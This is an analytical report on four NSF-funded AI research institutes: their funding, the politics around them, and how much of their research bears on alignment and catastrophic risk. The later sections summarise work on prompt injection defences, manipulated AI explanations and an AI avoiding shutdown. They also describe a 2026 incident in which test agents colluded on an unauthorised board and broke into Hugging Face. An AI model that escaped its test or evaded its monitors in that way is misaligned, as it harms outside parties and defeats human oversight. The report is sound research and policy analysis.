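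Gerard also expected the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to rely more on companies. He noted that a Google DeepMind system had produced the most accurate track forecasts for Atlantic storms so far in the 2025 season. That weakens the case for paying universities to build forecasting models. But universities have a stronger case for funding to study when forecasters should rely on a company's model, because a company has less reason to publish research showing when its customers should ignore its product.

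The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which joined AI2ES at the start and supplied much of the team that interviewed forecasters, may suffer a second setback. On 16 December 2025 the administration announced plans to dismantle it. The budget director, Russell Vought, called it "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country", according to Live Science's *Forced closure of premier US weather-modeling institute could endanger millions of Americans*. Holly Gilbert, NCAR's interim deputy director, replied that its research "directly applies to protecting the public". A month later the Senate passed a spending package without an amendment that would have protected NCAR's funding, as Eos reported.

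### Federal policy and its effect on the institutes

Most of the other federal decisions of 2025 and 2026 applied to NSF or to AI policy as a whole, and their effects on the four institutes are harder to trace.

In a statement of priorities on 18 April 2025, NSF said that its efforts to bring more people into science must not favour some groups over others. It also ruled out research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. It then cancelled many grants that it judged out of line with these priorities. *Big Cuts in Science Funding Threaten Research in Climate and Agriculture* (Anderson, 2025) reports that federal cuts to grants that year had passed $1 billion by October.

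TRAILS looked vulnerable to this policy. In its award abstract, TRAILS promises special attention to "historically marginalized and minoritized groups", and one of its two application areas is social media and similar systems. But NSF did not cancel the award, and almost five months after the statement, the record showed $17.19 million committed. The policy may still have affected what TRAILS's researchers chose to propose, which a funding record can't show.

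Congress cut NSF's budget much less than the president requested. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for about $3.9 billion for NSF, down from about $9 billion. The package that the Senate passed on 15 January 2026, by 85 votes to 14, gave NSF $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3 percent. For fiscal 2027 the administration's proposals included cutting NSF's network of ocean observatories from $39 million a year to $8 million, according to the American Institute of Physics. An agency planning for such a request may hold back awards even if Congress later rejects it.

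The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommended more investment in making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust, all of which the institutes study. But it also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan's stated aims were to win a global race in AI and keep ideological bias out of the systems that the government buys. NSF's spokesperson called the institutes "a key part" of the administration's AI strategy, but AI2ES lost its second term that same summer.

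NIST's role changed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the agency's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department wanted the center to work with companies on voluntary standards and to test for national-security risks. The change could affect TRAILS, which NIST co-funds and works with on research, but Ventsias (2026) still named NIST as a funder in August 2026.

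Critics object to the policy as well as the cuts. Hendrix (2026), in *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism*, interviewed Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, which is a TRAILS partner. Speaking about federal AI policy in general, Overton argued that the government builds racial inequality into future technology by repealing protections against biased AI and refusing to buy systems tuned to reduce bias. Adam Sobel, a climate scientist at Columbia University, makes a broader complaint in *Cuts, evictions, and job losses* (2026). He thinks American science succeeded because scientists largely ran its funding and awarded money on merit, and that politicians are now taking over. The budget office's remark about AI2ES gives that worry some support, since the office judged the research by its supposed politics. The evidence would be stronger if the office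 had made the decision.

### How TRAILS describes itself

According to the 2023 launch announcement, TRAILS would change AI from a practice "driven primarily by technological innovation" to one with more regard for ethics, human rights and "communities whose voices have been marginalized". MeriTalk quoted this wording from NSF, and TRAILS used it on its site in *NIST Partners with NSF on New Institute for Trustworthy AI*.

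In July 2025 TRAILS kept the structure of that sentence but changed the goal. It now wanted to move AI away from being driven "solely by technological development" and toward a practice that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. Innovation, which the institute had previously wanted to balance with other concerns, became one of its goals. TRAILS kept the reference to human rights but dropped the one to marginalized communities. By August 2026 the reference to competitiveness was gone too, and the announcement described systems that are "accountable and aligned with society's needs".

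TRAILS may not have changed its language to please the new administration, although the timing fits and an institute that depends on yearly payments has a motive. The three texts had different purposes. The first introduced a new institute, while the other two announced small grants. The University of Maryland's own launch release (2023) had already opened with promoting trust, reducing risks and educating the public. The older language also survived elsewhere. In July 2026 the College of Information's page still included a promise to help marginalized groups, and the August announcement included the phrase "a more diverse workforce".

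The subjects of the projects TRAILS funded are a better test. Four of the eight seed projects from January 2024 were mainly about bias, fairness or people with disabilities and their families. Judging by their short descriptions, none of the 17 later projects was. But the change came with the second round, in September 2024, before Donald Trump was re-elected, so he can't have caused it. Each round had only five to eight projects, so the change may be due to chance or to which researchers applied.

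TRAILS also kept funding work on participation, including the 2025 design study with young people and parents. So its public language changed more clearly after 2024 than its choice of subjects did. Showing that politics caused the change in language would require evidence such as earlier drafts, instructions from NSF or the announcement writers' recollections.

### Five-year terms in a fast-moving field

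TRAILS's founders submitted their full proposal in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their award runs until May 2028. By the time a team has hired students, run an experiment and published the results, companies have often replaced the models it tested.

The term does less harm than these dates suggest, because it fixes an institute's team and general subject but not every experiment. TRAILS researchers were testing ChatGPT within three months of the institute's start, and seed grants let the institute spend part of its money on new topics each year. A good test can also remain useful after the models it was built for are replaced, since researchers can run it again on new ones. In her 2026 slides, McGovern presented a test called ExtremeWeatherBench, whose cases include the Pacific Northwest in 2021 and atmospheric rivers around the world.

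Some work also needs long awards, because a doctorate takes about five years and forecasters learn to trust a tool over many storms. With shorter awards, researchers would spend more time on applications, which are already a burden. BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness* reports that Hal Daumé III, TRAILS's director, found one bid so much work that he skipped the next year and hesitated in the third. His team's final interview for the $20 million award lasted about four hours.

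A second term is the main chance to change an institute's agenda. The physics institute used machine learning to study physics in its first term, and in its second it will also use physics to study how AI works. AI2ES lost that chance just as weather forecasters were adopting a new generation of AI models.

TRAILS and ACTION will soon face the same decision. According to Granted, an institute must apply by the end of October in its fifth year, which is October 2027 for both, and NSF takes about six months to decide. If they apply then, they can expect an answer around April 2028, about a month before their money ends. That would give students halfway through a doctorate little notice. The institutes would also have to decide in 2027 which questions about AI will be worth studying until 2033.

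New teams can't currently apply. Granted found no open competition for institutes in September 2026, and NSF has not replaced its 2023 solicitation. A group wanting to start an institute on a problem that has become urgent since 2023, such as AI agents that break out of their test environments, would have to look for money elsewhere.

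## How far did the research reach alignment and catastrophic risk?

The institutes' research addresses robustness fairly often and alignment much less often. Nearly all the work relevant to catastrophic risk comes from ACTION and concerns computer security. These conclusions rest on two samples of papers, which can't show how many relevant papers any institute produced in total.

### Sorting the papers

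The smaller sample has ten research works from 2021 to 2026 whose funding notes name one of the four awards. A work counts as "direct" if its main question concerns the property, and as "indirect" if people working on that property could use the result with little change. For catastrophic risk, "direct" includes tests of skills that could contribute to very large harm.

| Work | Institute | Robustness | Alignment | Catastrophic risk |
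|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamalakis and colleagues: testing explanations | AI2ES | None | Indirect | None |
| Haynes and colleagues: testing uncertainty | AI2ES | Indirect | None | None |
| Si and colleagues: fact-checking with ChatGPT | TRAILS | None | Indirect | None |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues: watermarks | TRAILS | Direct | None | None |
| Hans and colleagues: Binoculars | TRAILS | Indirect | None | None |
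| Hans and colleagues: goldfish training | TRAILS | Indirect | None | None |
| Hoover and colleagues: DynaGuard | TRAILS | Indirect | Direct | Indirect |
| Yeke and colleagues: staged attack on utilities | ACTION | None | None | Indirect |
| Wang and colleagues: CyberGym | ACTION | None | None | Direct |
| Wei and colleagues: ownership of AI-assisted work | ARIA | None | Indirect | None |

Some of these works fit their labels only loosely. CyberGym tests only one step of an attack. DynaGuard checks whether a chatbot follows its owner's rules, which is alignment in the everyday sense, but it examines only the conversation and can't show why the chatbot broke a rule. The ten works were also chosen because they looked relevant to trust or safety, so a larger share of an institute's full output would probably bear on none of the three.

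The larger sample is 30 consecutive papers from the ACTION Institute's own list, dated from 9 December 2024 to 13 August 2025. The labels are based on the papers' titles and, for the few described below, on their main findings. The list doesn't show which papers the award paid for.

| Property | Direct | Indirect | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Alignment | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 2 | 27 |

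Of the six papers directly about robustness, two are about hostile inputs to language models. The other four are about malware that changes over time, recognising new kinds of input, reasoning problems longer than those in training, and statistical estimates that remain reliable when the data shift. Many of the 18 papers unrelated to robustness are ordinary computer science, such as network algorithms and viral marketing.

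The count depends a good deal on the dates chosen. Of the 30 papers that ACTION listed for July to November 2024, about a dozen concerned attacks on AI models or defences against them, compared with only four or five of the later 30.

Another reader would also move some papers between columns. The researchers behind *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* had three people independently classify a quarter of their papers, and they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

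kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their average kappa was 0.62. If two people would agree half the time by chance, this means they agree on 81 percent of the papers. They disagreed this often even after writing a coding scheme, so a difference of one or two papers in the tables above means little. Anyone who wants a bigger sample can start from NSF's public repository, which lists papers by award number.

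AI2ES is missing from the "direct" column for alignment partly because of how people use the word. CIRA, a weather research institute at Colorado State University, lists a 2022 paper by Imme Ebert-Uphoff and a co-author on how to score a neural network during training. Suppose a network predicts a storm 10 kilometres from where it actually forms. A score that compares the maps pixel by pixel counts both a false alarm and a miss, while a network that predicts no storm gets only the miss. Training on that score discourages the network from predicting storms, even though forecasters would prefer the slightly misplaced storm to none. This is a small, harmless case of a system learning what its designers measured instead of what they wanted, and weather researchers have studied it for years without calling it alignment.

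### What a search for severe risks turns up

Five subjects matter most to people who worry about advanced AI: models that deceive, oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, tests of dangerous capabilities, biological misuse, and loss of control.

| Subject | Funding note names an award | On ACTION's list, link to the award unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models | Nothing | Nothing |
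| Oversight of more capable systems | Nothing direct | One paper on manipulated explanations comes close |
| Dangerous-capability tests | CyberGym | One paper on finding flaws in code |
| Biological misuse | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Nothing | One paper on switching an AI off |

Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin (2024) built a statistical model of how people weigh an AI's recommendation and its explanation, then used it to alter the explanations so that people would decide as the researchers wanted. This worked across several tasks, and people often failed to notice anything odd. The experiments used ordinary decision aids, and the researchers manipulated the explanations themselves, but a more capable system that had learned to predict its supervisor could do the same without being asked.

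TRAILS's news pages point to more work on deception than its funding notes do. One headline from late 2025 reports that Furong Huang won a grant to study "evasive AI behavior". The grant came from Open Philanthropy rather than NSF. Open Philanthropy has long funded research on catastrophic risks.

### An AI that shares your goals may still avoid the off switch

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to be Switched Off?* comes closest to the traditional concerns of alignment researchers. It appeared in the alignment track of a leading AI conference in February 2025, and its six authors include Andrew Garber and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on controlling AI.

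Earlier theorists had found reason to hope that an AI would let a person switch it off. If the AI is unsure what the person wants, it gains by allowing this, because the person will stop it only when it is about to do something unwanted. But they assumed that the person knows everything the AI knows, and Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption.

In a made-up example, an AI maintains a server and wants exactly what the engineer in charge wants. The AI knows whether the next repair is minor or major, the engineer knows whether the server is quiet or busy, and neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of carrying out the repair in each case, compared with zero for stopping the AI.

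| Repair | Server quiet | Server busy |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | +3 | +1 |
| Major | +1 | −5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the engineer approves when the server is quiet, because she expects an average of +2, and switches the AI off when it is busy, because she expects −2. The average result is 1. If the AI instead does minor repairs without asking and waits only before major ones, the minor repairs bring an average of 2. When the AI waits, the engineer can infer that the repair is major, so she approves it only if the server is quiet, which brings an average of 0.5. The overall average is 1.25.

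The AI therefore serves the engineer better by acting without consulting her half the time. In this example, the problem would go away if the AI could tell her which repair it planned. Garber and colleagues found that more communication never makes the best achievable result worse, but limited communication can sometimes lead the AI to defer less often.

When the AI skips approval, the engineer can't tell from what she sees whether it did so because it knows the repair is harmless or because it has aims of its own. She could require it to ask every time. That would leave her 0.25 worse off on average in the example, but it would let her stop an AI whose goals were wrong. The model describes ideal players, not trained networks, so it can't show how often a real system would behave this way. It does show that giving an AI the right goals isn't enough to make it accept correction.

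### Does research on trust count as safety research?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argued for a broad definition of safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that engineers can't make AI safe by technical means alone, because the harm a system does depends on the people and institutions around it. They also said that no group of experts should decide alone which risks matter and whose values an AI should follow.

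By that standard, much of TRAILS's research on participation, fairness and local government is safety research. TRAILS describes its participatory design work in similar terms, as making technology that "aligns with the values and interests of diverse groups of people".

The conference review offers some evidence that the social side is neglected. Its researchers started with 241 papers from two conferences on AI and society that used the word "trustworthiness", and kept the 43 that really dealt with it. They concluded that even at these conferences, authors paid more attention to technical precision than to social and ethical questions. But a search for that word would miss social research that calls its subject power, labour or justice.

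People on the other side of the dispute also say their subject is neglected. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They called for large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Both complaints can be correct, because the reviewers compared social research with technical research on trust, while Bengio and his colleagues compared safety research with all AI publications.

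The main disagreement is over how much of what researchers learn from today's harms will carry over to more capable systems. An auditor can check a hospital's triage tool by comparing how it treats different groups of patients, because the tool behaves the same way during an audit as it does in normal use. Better statistics would not expose a system that behaved well only during audits. Research on institutions does carry over, because someone must have the authority to take a system out of service, and a reason to exercise that authority, however capable the system is.

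Lazar and Nelson can be right about what safety requires while research on deceptive systems still lacks support. Calling everything safety research makes that lack of support harder to see. A budget official could add up the four institutes' awards and report about $80 million for AI safety, although none of the ten works with confirmed funding notes is about deception or biological weapons.

Researchers within the institutes are aware of the disagreement. *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin et al., 2026) is about the conflicting worldviews behind "trustworthy AI." Eight George Washington University professors wrote it, including the leaders of TRAILS's research on sense-making and governance.

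### Safety scores that rise with capability

Technical safety research is also in dispute. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect work on safety or simply more capable models. The paper combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

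One way to measure this is to compare rankings:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If five models rank the same on a safety test as on capability, except that the third and fourth swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. With a correlation this high, a company could improve its safety score just by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety.

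Ren and colleagues found that scores on many benchmarks, including well-known tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, correlated strongly with models' capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, did not follow capability in the same way. HarmBench, from ACTION's list, measures this resistance.

This affects how to read several of the institutes' results. In the tests of Progent, hidden instructions fooled an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4 much less often than one using GPT-4o. Two models can't establish a trend, but anyone who compared an undefended agent using an older model with a defended agent using a newer one would credit the defence with some of the model's improvement. Shi and colleagues avoided this by testing the same model with and without Progent. Hoover and colleagues compared DynaGuard with the model they started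 from, which was the same size, and DynaGuard did better.

The uncertainty research at AI2ES is also sound. Haynes and colleagues used a ratio to identify an overconfident network that accuracy alone would not have revealed, because the network was about as accurate as the others.

CyberGym openly measures capability, so nobody could pass off a rising score as safety.

Truthfulness would matter even if it always increased with model size, and a company that stopped measuring it would not notice if that pattern broke. The practical lesson from Ren and colleagues is that a public funder with $4 million a year gets more from funding research on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves.

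### Four explanations for the gap

NSF's calls for proposals never asked an institute to study catastrophic risk, so teams had no reason to build a bid around it. But the 2021 solicitation left room for the subject by saying that institutes "might also address new foundational AI research priorities" arising from rapid advances in AI. The wording of the calls seems to have had little influence on individual papers, since ACTION's members published a good deal on attacks against AI models despite NSF's warning. The calls therefore explain the lack of an institute devoted to severe risk better than they explain why so few papers deal with it.

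The institutes' application domains are a strong explanation for the limited work on alignment at AI2ES, since deceiving a supervisor isn't a risk with a model that forecasts hail. The explanation is weaker for TRAILS, because research on law and society could easily include a study of who can order a dangerous system shut down. It fails for ACTION, because cybersecurity led its researchers directly to study dangerous capabilities and agents that follow the wrong person's instructions.

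**Researchers' interests.** The people an institute recruits seem to matter more than its theme. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, named Russell among the Berkeley members of ACTION. He co-wrote the one paper about the off switch, though nothing in ACTION's cybersecurity theme called for it. NSF allowed a researcher to be a senior member of only one proposal in each round, so if Russell was a senior member of ACTION's bid, he could not also have joined a bid for the trustworthy AI theme.

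Huang's grant suggests another reason. Researchers who want to study deceptive models can apply to private foundations that specialise in the subject, so they have less need for an institute's money. The institutes' members may therefore do more of this research than the institutes' record shows.

**Access and computing.** Most of an institute's $4 million a year goes on people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is more than 25 years of an institute's budget. The gap has since widened. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest a combined $725 billion in 2026, mainly in AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). At that rate, they spend an institute's annual budget about every three minutes. NSF also barred universities from pledging their own money in their proposals, so they could not narrow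 the gap that way.

But much safety research doesn't involve training a large model. Testing a commercial model on 1,000 tasks, ten times each, costs $20,000 at $2 an attempt. The smallest seed grant TRAILS made in August 2026 was $40,000. The off-switch paper needed hardly any computing, and researchers can deliberately train small models to deceive, then test ways of catching them.

Access is the harder limit, because a university that pays to use a model over the internet normally can't inspect its internals, remove its safeguards or test it before release. Companies sometimes make exceptions, as they did for the ExploitGym study, but this gives them some influence over what outsiders can test.

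Lack of access explains the shortage of tests on the most advanced models, but not why the ten credited works include no theory of deception and no experiments on it with small models. Researchers' interests and the other funders available explain that better. A direct test would compare the papers that the same people published under their institute award with those they published under other grants in the same years.

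### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in that test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

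METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

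Progent's approach could have helped, but only with actions that pass through its checking program. A list of permissions could have limited agents' connections to the test machines, and the solver would have sent any broader request to a person. However, an agent in a hacking test has to run its own code, and if it finds a flaw in the test environment, it can go around the checker. CyberGym had already shown that agents can find previously unknown flaws. The agents best at finding them most need this test and are also the most likely to escape from it.

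*StruQ*, a 2025 paper on ACTION's list by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, presents a way to train models to ignore instructions from strangers. Their software puts the user's instructions and outside data in separate channels, and they train the model to follow only what arrives in the instruction channel. This would help keep agents from joining if they joined because a message told them to. It would help much less if they were already trying to understand the scorer, because they could use the information in a message about Hugging Face without following any instructions.

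A guard such as DynaGuard could have checked the messages against a rule like "Do not contact systems outside the test". Even a mediocre guard can do well when there are so many messages to check. If it missed 27 percent of violations, each independently, its chance of missing ten in a row would be about two in a million. In practice the misses would not be independent, since agents' jargon that caused one miss would cause others. A guard that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 70,000 messages would also give the staff 700 to read. And it could check the board only if someone had connected it to the board, which OpenAI had never set up.

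METR's judgement about motive depends on being able to read the agents' reasoning. If the agents had reasoned in hidden states, as the model built by Geiping and colleagues does, investigators would have had less evidence. Si and colleagues' experiment is also a reason for caution about relying on an agent's own account, since people who read ChatGPT's wrong explanations did worse than chance.

The intrusion also supports Lazar and Nelson's view, because part of the failure was organisational. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible. Zoe Szajnfarber's TRAILS project on lessons from aviation, which in July 2025 was a plan with a seed grant, could lead to clearer duties to monitor such tests and report escapes.

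None of the ten credited works, and no title among ACTION's 30, addresses why agents that were supposed to work alone began to cooperate. ACTION's plan includes agents that work together while an adversary interferes, but the adversary is an outsider. None of these researchers studied how training leads a model to care about the program that scores it, or how a company can test an agent's hacking skills without giving it the means to escape.

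At a hypothetical price of $5 an hour per agent, a full reproduction with 1,200 agents running for three days would cost $432,000, more than a tenth of an institute's yearly budget. Researchers could run a small version inexpensively by putting ten agents that use an open model on computers with no outside connection. They could leave the agents an unauthorised way to exchange files and vary whether the scoring program is visible. They could then measure how often the agents used the channel, and whether those that did were more likely to break the rules of the test.
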